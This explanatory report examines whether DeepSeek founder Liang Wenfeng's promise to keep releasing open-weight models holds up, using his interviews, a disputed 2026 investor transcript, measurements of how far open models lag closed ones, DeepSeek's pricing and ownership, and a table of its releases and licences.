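# Liang Wenfeng and DeepSeek's commitment to releasing open-weight models

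## Liang's interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang Wenfeng is a Chinese engineer and fund manager who founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek trains large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes them for anyone to download, while its best-known American rivals keep their strongest models on their own servers. Liang said in July 2024 that DeepSeek would not do the same, in the second of two long interviews with Waves (暗涌, also translated as DarkWaves or An Yong), a publication of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. When DeepSeek became world news in January 2025, those interviews made up most of what he had said publicly about the company. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile from that month on Fidelity's site, mentions no other media interviews.

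### A hedge fund with ten thousand chips

Liang studied electronics and communication engineering at Zhejiang University, earned a master's degree in 2010 and went into algorithmic stock trading. In 2015 he and several college friends founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine-learning models to trade. Its portfolio exceeded $13 billion by the end of 2021, according to *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025).

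High-Flyer also bought more graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, than its trading required. Its first supercomputer held 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. The second, in 2021, held about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and cost 1 billion yuan. The US government later restricted sales of such chips to China, so few Chinese companies could match High-Flyer's stockpile.

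In April 2023 High-Flyer announced that it would pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A month later it set up DeepSeek as a separate company under Liang. Lazarus adds a motive that Liang left out of his own account, which is that regulators were pressuring quantitative funds at the time and the government wanted more work on advanced AI. High-Flyer provided money, chips and some of the first staff. Liang had also talked to venture capitalists, but they wanted products and an exit sooner than he wanted to provide them.

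### What "open" means

A trained language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, tuned during training. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and alter it without asking its maker. Anyone may download the file for an open-weight model. The maker of a closed model keeps the file, and outsiders use the model through a website or an API, a paid interface that lets other programs send it requests.

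In the stricter sense, "open source" also requires releasing the training code and enough information about the training data for someone else to rebuild the model. Weights alone are closer to a finished program than to its source code. Liang nevertheless uses "open source" (开源) for what DeepSeek does, and most of the press follows him. This loose usage weakens any promise he makes to stay open, because a company could withhold its data and training code forever and still truthfully say that it had not gone closed.

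### May 2023: sharing "most" of the results

The first interview appeared on 23 May 2023, when DeepSeek had a name and a small team but no model. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) asked why a quantitative fund would want to build one.

Liang said the models had no direct connection with finance. Many of High-Flyer's early staff had worked on AI before succeeding in trading, he said, and AGI was probably among the hardest things they could try next. He wanted to test the conjecture that human thinking may essentially be a language process, in which case a language model could produce something like human intelligence. When pressed for a commercial reason, he said there probably wasn't one, because basic research earns a poor return.

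When Yu asked about the business model, Liang said DeepSeek's current thinking was that it could publish most of its training results and still make this fit with commercial work. He hoped that even a small app could use large models cheaply, and he did not want the technology to be monopolized by a few people and companies. He said the big firms might tie their models to their own platforms, "while ours are open".

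This is a tentative plan, not yet a promise, because "most" leaves room to hold things back and "training results" could mean weights, papers or both. Liang's reasons also changed a little over the next year. In 2023 he defended openness by talking about who gets to use the technology. In 2024 he gave that as a reason for low prices and defended openness mainly on other grounds.

Liang had already partly given his other reasons, though. He told Yu that no company, large or small, could quickly build a technical lead big enough to crush its rivals, because language models were all based on published papers and code. He expected both big firms and start-ups to have their own models by 2024. He said that anyone willing to start from public work could replicate existing models cheaply. At that point, DeepSeek was benefiting from other people's openness and had not given anything away itself.

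### July 2024: the moat

In May 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model. According to Waves, it reduced the cost of inference (running a model to answer requests) to 1 yuan per million tokens, or word fragments, about a seventieth of the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu AI cut one of its prices five days later, ByteDance matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also made cuts. Liang told Waves that he had not meant to start a price war, and that DeepSeek had calculated its costs and added a small margin.

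The costs had fallen because of changes in the model's design, chiefly one called multi-head latent attention (MLA). As a language model writes an answer, it keeps a record of all the text so far to refer back to, and with long texts this record fills the chip's memory. MLA compresses the record to 5 to 13 per cent of its usual size. DeepSeek then explained MLA in a public paper.

DeepSeek's advantage was a cheaper design, and it had just published how that design worked. Waves asked Liang whether others would copy it, and what moat, or lasting advantage, would keep competitors from catching up.

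Liang replied that closed source gives only a short-lived moat when a technology is disruptive, and that OpenAI's secrecy will not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's moat is therefore its team, whose members learn as they work, build up know-how and form an organisation that can innovate again. In his view, DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing. He also described openness as more a cultural act than a commercial one, because engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work and a company that gives things away attracts people.

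Closed source could be a poor moat and DeepSeek could still lose something by publishing. Liang's claim about culture also fits poorly with the rest of his argument. If openness attracts better researchers, who are scarce across the field, then the culture is a means to commercial advantage. Elsewhere in the interview, Liang gave a plainly strategic reason for openness. He argued that Nvidia leads because a whole Western community of researchers and companies can see the next generation of technology coming, while Chinese chip projects struggle because they get their information second-hand. He said China needed a community of its own. He also hoped that other firms would build products on DeepSeek's models while DeepSeek did the basic research, and open models suit that arrangement.

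### "We won't go closed-source"

Waves (暗涌) then pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started open and turned closed, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. In the Chinese text, Liang answered 我们不会闭源 ("we will not go closed"). He added that having a strong technical ecosystem first was more important.

Liang attached no condition or time limit to his answer about going closed-source. A moment later, when Waves asked about raising money, he said he had no plans "in the short term", so the lack of a similar qualifier in the earlier answer looks deliberate. He said in the same interview that research and innovation would "always" (永远) be DeepSeek's first priority, but he did not use that word about openness. He also did not say which models he meant, how soon after training they would be released, or on what terms. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*,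 an annotated translation of the interview, credits the company with a commitment to "open sourcing all of its models", but Liang did not tell Waves that DeepSeek would open-source all of them.

In Chinese, Liang speaks of an ecosystem coming "first" (先). The word may only add emphasis, but it could also be read as leaving room for DeepSeek to stop releasing open models once it has that ecosystem. The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) omits the word.

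### What would count against him

The translations also differ on the moat. Sun (2025), in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, independently translated the key sentences, so there are four English versions to compare with the Chinese.

| Version | A moat from closed source is … | Publishing … | Open source is … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 暗涌 (Chinese) | 短暂的 (brief) | loses nothing | more like a cultural act than a commercial one |
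| Yu, in Cosmia Nebula's translation | "short-lived" | "nothing is lost" | "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" |
| ChinaTalk | "temporary" | does "not cost us anything" | "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" |
| The China Academy | "fleeting" | brings no "significant losses" | "cultural, not just commercial" |
| Sun | "short-lived" | "we don't lose anything" | "more of a cultural behaviour than a business one" |

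The China Academy's wording makes Liang sound more cautious about losses than he was, and "not just commercial" allows for a business motive that he had played down. "Temporary" is the loosest translation of how he described the moat, because it could also describe a patent that lasts twenty years. Liang does not say in any of the five versions that closed source provides no moat.

Because Liang called the moat "short-lived", refuting him would take a closed model that rivals failed to match for a long time, and he never said how long. A single closed model that stayed ahead of everyone for a few months would be enough to refute only the stronger claim that there is "no moat". His next sentence is easier to refute. Its Chinese verb, 赶超, means to catch up *and overtake*, but the English versions say only "catch up".

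### The test so far

The natural test of the gap between open and closed models is to measure how long an open model takes to match a closed one after its release. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, does roughly this, with a separate set of benchmarks for each period. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely known "reasoning" model, came out in September 2024, and a DeepSeek model closed the initial gap eight and a half months later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led open models for 4.8 months, until Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot passed it. The time to catch up roughly halved from one period to the next.

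That is good evidence for Liang's view, but he had weaker evidence when he spoke and was largely making a forecast. On the same measure, open models did not catch up even with GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, until July 2024, the month of the interview.

The closed laboratories keep releasing new models, however. Cloutier and colleagues count one from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average in the latest period, so by the time a follower has spent 4.8 months matching one model, about three newer ones will be out. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, measured the gap by comparing the best open-weight model on each day since January with earlier leading models. On average, the most recent leading model that was not significantly better was four months old. The gap rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher. Epoch thinks that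 even this may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and it can compare them only with models that the closed laboratories have chosen to release. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page later estimated that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October 2026.

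A persistent lag of this size is compatible with "short-lived", but it suggests that secrecy may repeatedly gain a developer time. A few months in the lead are worth a great deal of money: Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025. Liang partly conceded the point. He told Waves that there are no secrets in technology, but that repeating the work takes time and money, which is why Nvidia's moat is wide in practice.

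It is much less clear whether secrecy gives closed laboratories this time, because they also have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing power at over ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu together. If OpenAI published everything tomorrow, it would probably still lead most open developers for some time. So the lag is better read as an upper limit on the effect of closing a model than as a measure of it. The same essay argues that followers gain most by training on the outputs of the leading models, which Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing. This helps Liang's argument, because competitors can learn some of a closed model's abilities from the answers its owner sells. A laboratory that kept its best model to itself, or to chosen customers, would reveal less, and its moat might last longer.

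Rivals have overtaken OpenAI, but the clearest cases are other closed companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, against 150 for GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier, though the error ranges overlap. In a separate comparison of American and Chinese models, Epoch found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States.

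### Does publishing lose nothing?

The claim that openness is free has to be judged instead by what rivals did with DeepSeek's work. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is a convenient case because it was also the first to respond to the 2024 price cut. Its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes a model that uses MLA and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a later DeepSeek design in which a small extra component selects the earlier passages worth consulting, so the model does not have to consult them all. This cuts the attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

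Waves was right that others would copy MLA. Copying also took little training. Z.ai adapted its model to the sparse design with 20 billion tokens, while DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion for DeepSeek-V3.2, about fifty times as many. GLM-5, released in February 2026, scored 146.6 on Epoch's index, about the same as the 146.5 of DeepSeek-V3.2, released ten weeks earlier. A borrowed attention design makes a model cheaper to run but cannot by itself explain that score. Still, a direct competitor had used DeepSeek's research to save money on an equally good model, which is hard to reconcile with "loses nothing" if DeepSeek wants paying customers.

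Liang would presumably answer that the team had already moved on. The case gives him some support, since sparse attention was a second invention published by the same company. "Nothing is lost" holds up reasonably well for a laboratory that cares about staying inventive and not much about sales. Liang described DeepSeek that way in July 2024. He said that cloud services were not its main goal and that money had "never" been its problem, and it had no outside investors to satisfy. It was also not giving away a lead, since by his estimate the best Chinese work needed about four times the computing power of the best foreign work to get the same result.

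An interview from such a moment is decent evidence of what a founder intended, but poor evidence of what he will do once a release means giving up revenue or a real lead over rivals. That same month, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, his company Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". DeepSeek's circumstances have changed too. In 2026, 证券时报 (Securities Times) reported that China's state chip fund was to invest in the company at a valuation above 300 billion yuan. A transcript also began to circulate that year in which Liang explains open source to a room of investors. The copy on Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, carries a warning that neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed it.

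## What Liang told investors in 2026

The transcript covers a meeting of nearly four hours, and copies spread on Chinese social media in July 2026. Huxiu (虎嗅) published one as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026). The file dates the meeting to 20 May. Speech-recognition software produced the text, an AI system edited it, and the original did not separate the speakers. Huxiu had not obtained the recording and cautioned that names, numbers and wording might be wrong.

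Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) asked DeepSeek about the text for *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, an article in the business outlet Yicai, but got no reply. Three days later, *Low profile, high AI ambition* (Feng, 2026) still had no official confirmation. In October, *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (Kong Yuexin 孔月昕, 2026) quoted the talk as Liang's own words, also without citing any confirmation.

Indirect evidence suggests that the transcript is broadly accurate. On 22 May, two days after the date on the file, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. DeepSeek then paused its second funding round in July. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) attributes the pause partly to Liang's frustration at online reports of his comments to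 investors, though Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. A forger could have drawn on the May report, but it seems less likely that Liang would halt a deal over remarks he never made.

Single words are much less reliable. In one copy, Liang describes open-sourcing as giving up profit to benefit others. Huxiu's copy has "not open-sourcing" (不开源) at the same point, which makes no sense in context.

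### Restraint as a strategy

Liang began by saying that DeepSeek has no performance targets and little formal structure, so it relies on a shared vision to organise its staff, and that this vision requires openness. He called a stable team the company's only core interest and said that giving work away helps keep the staff together.

Much of what Liang said repeated his 2024 remarks on openness as culture. He added a contrast with Zhipu, saying that its openness felt forced, while DeepSeek had wanted to be open all along. He offered no evidence about Zhipu's motives. The contrast matters mainly as a hint about whether each company will keep its models open, since a company that opens them reluctantly will presumably stop when it can.

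His other argument was commercial. He said a traditional software company might have a market of a few billion dollars a year, and open-sourcing its product could destroy most of it. But AI might eventually make up a tenth of GDP. He argued that no company could keep something that large to itself, because others would find ways to stop it, so a company that wants to survive has to share.

From there he argued that a company is more likely to succeed if it limits its own gains. A firm that wants 5 per cent of world GDP will lose to one that would settle for 1 per cent, which will lose to one that would settle for 0.1 per cent, and so on until the share is too small for a company to survive on.

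By itself, this is an argument for low prices, which a closed company can also offer and later raise. Liang also said that a company needs a mechanism to limit its own gains. Open weights can serve as that mechanism, because anyone may run the model and undercut a developer that charges too much.

He was more cautious about future models than in 2024, when he said flatly that DeepSeek would not go closed-source. In the transcript he says that DeepSeek will open-source its work and that its strongest models will 可能 (anything from "may" to "probably") be open too. Liu paraphrased the word as 大概率 ("most likely"), and Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) has "likely". This does not strictly retract his 2024 answer, which never mentioned the strongest models. But his reason for staying open was that he saw no necessary advantage in being closed, and that view could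 change.

Liang said more firmly that DeepSeek would not release a weaker model while running a better one for its own customers. That would still allow the company to keep a model for internal use.

### Ten months to recover the hardware

DeepSeek lets companies use its weights for free. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out that a business that runs a model on its own machines therefore pays DeepSeek nothing, so revenue from business customers must come from the API. Open weights also put that revenue at risk, because a cloud company can download the same model and sell access to it for less.

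Liang's answer was to keep the price low enough that this isn't worth doing. DeepSeek sets API prices so that a batch of servers pays for itself in about ten months. He equated this with a sixfold profit, which fits the five-year life he gave for Nvidia chips, although strictly the figure is income of six times the hardware cost. He estimated that Huawei's chips last three years at most, which would give a multiple of no more than 3.6. He did not say whether the ten months allow for electricity and staff.

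At that price, he said, outside hosts cannot make money from DeepSeek's models because they cannot run them as cheaply. He thought Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times higher. But by his own numbers, a host that needed three times as much hardware as DeepSeek for the same work would recover its money in 30 months and could still earn a profit over five years. Ignoring other costs, its hardware would have to cost six times as much as DeepSeek's for it to make no profit over that period. A slow return may still put most companies off when chips are scarce and have better uses.

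Liang accepted that openness would hurt DeepSeek if it wanted a hundredfold profit, because another company hosting its models could then undercut it even with perhaps twenty times its costs. Open weights cost DeepSeek little revenue only as long as it doesn't try to charge much more than it does now.

Liang presented the low price as restraint. He said demand barely responds to price at this level, so doubling the price would nearly double revenue. When DeepSeek cut one model's price by three quarters, employees cheered in the company chat. Someone at the investor meeting wrote on the screen that a ten-month payback was too profitable, and Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices.

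But an open-weight developer that doubled its price would also make hosting its models twice as lucrative for other companies. Keeping prices low to deter competitors is a common tactic called limit pricing, and outsiders can't easily distinguish it from restraint.

### Giving away the inference software

On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers. Such software distributes requests across thousands of chips and largely determines how much work each chip does. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think it is probably far more efficient for DeepSeek's models than the existing open tools, and say no other leading laboratory had shared its internal system before. They expect hosting companies to adopt it quickly and either cut their prices or keep the savings.

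In May Liang said openness was safe because others could not match DeepSeek's costs. Five months later DeepSeek gave them part of what they needed to do so. A host that matched DeepSeek's costs could charge half as much and still recover the cost of its hardware in 20 months. If DeepSeek were open only when it had nothing to lose by it, it would have had little reason to take that risk.

The release does fit other things Liang said in May. He said he worried only that others would run DeepSeek's models badly, not that they would use them to compete with it, and he was willing to help even Alibaba and Zhipu reproduce its work. Gao Xi, a DeepSeek research engineer, made a similar case publicly in November, when he told a conference in Wuzhen that the opponent in AI is "the passing time" and not other developers, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help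 AGI Arrive Faster* (2026).

But DeepSeek may not have given up much. It reported a cache hit rate of 96 per cent on the input to its V4.1 Flash model, meaning it had already processed nearly all of that text and could reuse the results. A host with less traffic could probably reuse less, whatever software it ran. Liang had also said that a company could know everything about DeepSeek's methods and still struggle to organise the work needed to match its costs.

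Prices are a bigger worry for DeepSeek than they were in May. In *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, Huang Tianyuan (黄天媛, 2026) lists price cuts by OpenAI, Alibaba and Tencent, including an 80 per cent cut on an OpenAI model, and argues that rivals are quickly catching up with DeepSeek on value for money.

### How reasonable is the profit?

DeepSeek also published an income figure with DeepInfer, $38 per chip per hour at off-peak rates, which allows a rough check on the ten-month rule. Ten months of continuous work at that rate would bring in about $277,000, or roughly 1.9 million yuan. High-Flyer paid about 100,000 yuan per chip for its 2021 cluster. Newer chips cost much more, but probably not nineteen times as much, so a busy cluster seems to pay for itself well before ten months. Idle chips and the free chatbot would lengthen the payback period for the company as a whole.

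Other estimates of the margin are also high. In February 2025 DeepSeek published an analysis that put daily API income from its R1 model at $562,027, with a profit margin of 545 per cent, according to ChinaTalk. A margin above 100 per cent must be a share of cost, so income was about 6.5 times cost, close to the sixfold figure Liang gave investors. Brand and Lambert cite an outside estimate that DeepSeek now earns a gross margin of up to 90 per cent of revenue, which would make revenue up to ten times cost. At the top of that range, if hardware made up most of the cost and lasted five years, it would pay for itself in about six months.

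These margins would be enormous in most industries. Liang can call them reasonable because they leave out the cost of developing the models. According to figures Huang cites from The Information, DeepSeek as a whole had a net loss of about 715 million yuan on revenue of about 475 million from January to July 2026, and spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure.

But annualized revenue rose from under $500 million to $1 billion in about three months, according to Kong, while anyone could download the weights for free. That supports Liang's view that openness costs little revenue, although nobody can know what DeepSeek would have earned with closed models. In May he thought $1 billion a year would roughly cover all the company's costs. The company had spent more than that on infrastructure in seven months, so his estimate now looks low, unless investors' money pays for the chips.

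### A strategy for a company that is behind

Most of the evidence for a less flattering explanation of Liang's openness also comes from his talk. He said that the only real gap between DeepSeek and the leading American companies was resources, above all computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. He estimated that it would need 50,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's latest to train a model as large as the biggest American ones.

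A company in that position cannot serve everyone who might want its models, so it loses little when others host them. It has no overall lead to lose by releasing them, and doing so brings it recruits, attention and free help from outside developers. On this reading, DeepSeek will keep releasing open weights until it catches up or its shareholders object to giving the product away.

Liang made two other remarks that strengthen the sceptical case. He named cost, time and user experience as the lasting differences between AI companies, which again gives some value to a head start. He also said that DeepSeek builds its models mainly to help it develop the next ones. If a model speeds up its owner's research, publishing it speeds up rivals' research too. Liang did not discuss this drawback, which would be greatest for the strongest models.

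The government could also withdraw its support. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that state support had contributed substantially to the development of Chinese open-weight models and was not guaranteed to continue.

DeepInfer is the best evidence against the sceptics' view, because publishing it went against a commercial interest that Liang himself had described. But even if DeepSeek releases models because it is convenient, that motive could last a long time. Liang expected shortages of Chinese chips to continue through 2028. He put DeepSeek one to two years behind the United States and hoped to cut the gap to between three and six months, but thought it unrealistic to overtake American companies across the board with so much less computing power. If he is right, DeepSeek will remain a challenger for years, and even sceptics should expect it to keep releasing models for most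 of that time. The two explanations lead to different predictions mainly about what DeepSeek would do if it took the lead.

### Investors without votes

Shareholder pressure, the other possible trigger, depends on who controls the company. DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, after years of refusing such investment. Liu, citing a company database, puts the total at about 51 billion yuan. According to press reports, Liang contributed about 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund reportedly put in just under 1 billion. One investor told Liu it declined to take part because DeepSeek disclosed too little about how it would make money and how investors could eventually sell their stakes.

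Information about later events comes from press reports. In August the financial site Jinrongjie (金融界) relayed a report that DeepSeek had restarted the second round, seeking 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 500 billion (*宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售*, 2026). By late October the reported sum had doubled to 100 billion, but Kong says the round has not yet closed. Reuters reported in September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). Kong adds that the company reportedly plans to file its prospectus by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027.

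The evidence on control is firmer because it comes from a stock-market filing. The robot maker Unitree, which was selling shares to DeepSeek, published DeepSeek's statement about its own ownership. Jinrongjie reports that Liang directly owned 31.0 per cent of DeepSeek and controlled another 68.7 per cent through two partnerships, for a total of 99.7 per cent. Huang explains that most first-round investors hold their stakes through a partnership that Liang controls. These investors have no votes and cannot sell for five years.

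So these investors cannot outvote Liang on whether to release a model. A listing would bring in public shareholders, and Huang expects them to pay more attention to spending, revenue and growth than to individual technical breakthroughs. When an investor raised this in May, Liang said DeepSeek should be able to satisfy the stock market and still pursue AGI. He thought that, in the worst case, API sales alone could support a listed company.

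Pressure could also come from the staff. Liang said the first round had made the team more stable because employees now held valuable stock options. Those options also give the employees who cheered a price cut a personal reason to care about revenue. For now Liang controls the decision, so nobody else at DeepSeek can hold him to his promise.

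## The models DeepSeek has released and their licences

Outsiders cannot enforce Liang's promise, but they can compare it with what DeepSeek has published. From May 2024 to October 2026, the company made 17 main releases of general-purpose language models. It published the weights for all but one, a preview of its first reasoning model.

The dates of hosted access below come mostly from DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), which records when each model reached the API. The table leaves out five smaller entries from 2024: updates to V2 and V2.5, and versions of a coding model that DeepSeek later merged into V2.5. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights.

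| Release | Hosted access | Weights | Licence for the weights | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | May 2024 | same month | DeepSeek Model License | 236 billion |
| V2.5 | 5 Sept 2024 | same month | DeepSeek Model License | 236 billion |
| R1-Lite-Preview | 20 Nov 2024, chat only | never | none | undisclosed |
| V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | same day | DeepSeek Model License | 671 billion |
| R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | same day | MIT | 671 billion |
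| V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | same month | MIT | 671 billion |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | same month | MIT | 671 billion |
| V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | same month | MIT | 671 billion |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 Sept 2025 | same month | MIT | 671 billion |
| V3.2-Exp | 29 Sept 2025 | same month | MIT | 671 billion |
| V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | same month | MIT | 671 billion |
| V4 preview (Pro and Flash) | 24 April 2026 | same day | MIT | 1.6 trillion and 284 billion |
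| V4-Flash-0731 | 31 July 2026 | 30 July | MIT | 284 billion |
| V4-Pro-0813 (general release) | 13 Aug 2026 | 13 Aug | MIT | 1.7 trillion |
| V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 21 Aug 2026 | reportedly about ten days later | MIT | undisclosed |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 Sept 2026 | 9 Sept | MIT | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 Oct 2026 | 17 Oct | MIT | same as V4.1-Flash |

Two sets of weights are dated one day before the corresponding hosted model, probably because of time zones. The July date comes from NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 flash 0731* (2026), and the September date comes from *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its open-source program.

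DeepSeek's log lists no new language model after October. The company has since released DeepInfer, code that runs V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that shares linked to Huawei's computing business surged on 2 December after the release.

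### From DeepSeek's own licence to MIT

DeepSeek released the weights of V2, V2.5 and the original V3 under a licence it wrote itself, the DeepSeek Model License. It let anyone use, change and sell the models without paying DeepSeek, but banned certain uses. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms and summarises them by machine, lists among the bans fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, discrimination based on personal characteristics, and anything that exploits or harms minors. Anyone who passed on the model, or a new model made from it, had to bind the next user to the same rules. DeepSeek also reserved the right to restrict access remotely if someone broke the rules, although it is hard to see how it could do so for copies stored on another company's machines.

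DeepSeek advertised V3 in December 2024 as "fully open-source". The licence alone made that claim wrong, because the usual definition of open source rules out any restriction on what people use the software for, including bans like these that few people would object to.

A month later, DeepSeek (2025) announced a "License Update" that put R1's code and weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell them for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice attached. The update covered only R1, so the original V3 stayed under the old terms, even though DeepSeek had built R1 from V3's base model. DeepSeek moved the V3 line to MIT with V3-0324 in March 2025.

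When DeepSeek announced R1, it also allowed customers to use the API's outputs for "fine-tuning & distillation". Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, on another's answers. This permission matters separately from the licence on the weights because customers who use R1 only through the API are bound by DeepSeek's terms of service. DeepSeek itself released six small models distilled from R1, four based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

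DeepSeek lets rivals train their own models on R1's outputs, which is a real concession if followers gain as much from a leading model's outputs as Epoch AI thinks. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of training on Claude's outputs in the same way.

In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, an undated disclosure on its website, DeepSeek states that it publishes "all model weights, parameters, and inference tool code" under the MIT License. Notices for individual models confirm the licence for R1, the V4 models and V4.1-Flash. The table's entries for V4-Flash-Vision-Exp and V4.1-Flash-1017 are based on the general statement. That statement seems to describe the company's current practice accurately, but "all" is too strong for its earlier models, because of V3's licence and R1-Lite-Preview.

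### The missing preview and the late weights

DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview in its chatbot on 20 November 2024 but never offered it through the API. In its launch notice, DeepSeek (2024) wrote "Open-source models & API coming soon!", and two months later it released R1 with open weights and API access. R1 was a different model from the preview, which had fewer parameters and a different base, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*.

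DeepSeek kept its word if "models" meant the finished R1 series, which it released quickly and which was better than the preview people were trying in November. That is the more natural reading of a notice about a preview. DeepSeek broke its word if it meant the preview itself, which it never released. The case is weak evidence that the company wanted to keep its models closed, but it does show that DeepSeek has been willing to run a model for the public without ever publishing it.

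DeepSeek released the weights of the final V4-Pro, though for a few hours the model looked like a second exception. DeepSeek (2026) announced it without mentioning weights. On 12 August, American time, Willison (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* that it was available by API only and that he could not confirm any plan to release the weights. He then added an update saying they were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as an 893-gigabyte download. NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026) dates the weights to 13 August, the day of the official launch.

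DeepSeek took longer to release the weights of V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, an experimental model that can also read images. It again mentioned only the API at launch, and the weights reportedly followed about ten days later. DeepSeek replaced the model on 10 September, 20 days after it came out, so for about half of that time only DeepSeek could run it.

DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash in September with links to the weights and a technical paper, and promised to work with outside developers on software to run it. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* confirms that the weights were available at launch under the MIT License. The release does not fit a retreat from open weights, which the two August announcements might have suggested.

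The speech services are a better candidate for a second exception. On 13 November 2026 DeepSeek began selling speech recognition, speech synthesis and text recognition through its API, along with the web search, file reading and safety checks that its own chatbot uses. In the log entry, DeepSeek names no speech model, links to no weights, and describes only a demonstration chat program as open-sourced. The count of 17 excludes these services because they are not general-purpose language models, but a strict reading of "all model weights" would cover whatever models run them.

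DeepSeek's search engine is also closed. The company says it built the engine itself and that the engine indexes hundreds of billions of web pages. Liang never promised to publish a search engine, and an index that size would be hard to distribute. But a company that downloads V4.1-Flash to build a chatbot has to find its own search, file reader and safety filter, or rent DeepSeek's. DeepSeek can therefore sell services that nobody can copy from the weights, which may make it easier for the company to keep releasing weights.

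### What the weights are worth

V4 is a good test of whether DeepSeek publishes its strong models or keeps them for customers, because it was the company's largest model and its first new generation in more than a year.

DeepSeek (2026) released the V4 preview in two sizes. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion, and V4-Flash uses 13 billion out of 284 billion. DeepSeek said V4-Pro beat every open model in mathematics, science and coding, and trailed only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on general knowledge. But it also wrote that V4's results suggested an overall lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier (quoted in *DeepSeek previews new AI model that ‘closes the gap’ with frontier models*). A few weeks later, Epoch AI estimated a similar lag for the best open models.

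In the V4-Flash-0731 update, DeepSeek kept the model's size and architecture and redid only the last stage of training, yet it did far better on agent tasks than the larger V4-Pro preview. V4.1-Flash then outperformed the final V4-Pro on most of those tasks. Its model card, reproduced in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, gives it 90.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 89.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored only 36.8 against 56.3 for Opus. The October update raised V4.1-Flash's score on that exam to 42.6.

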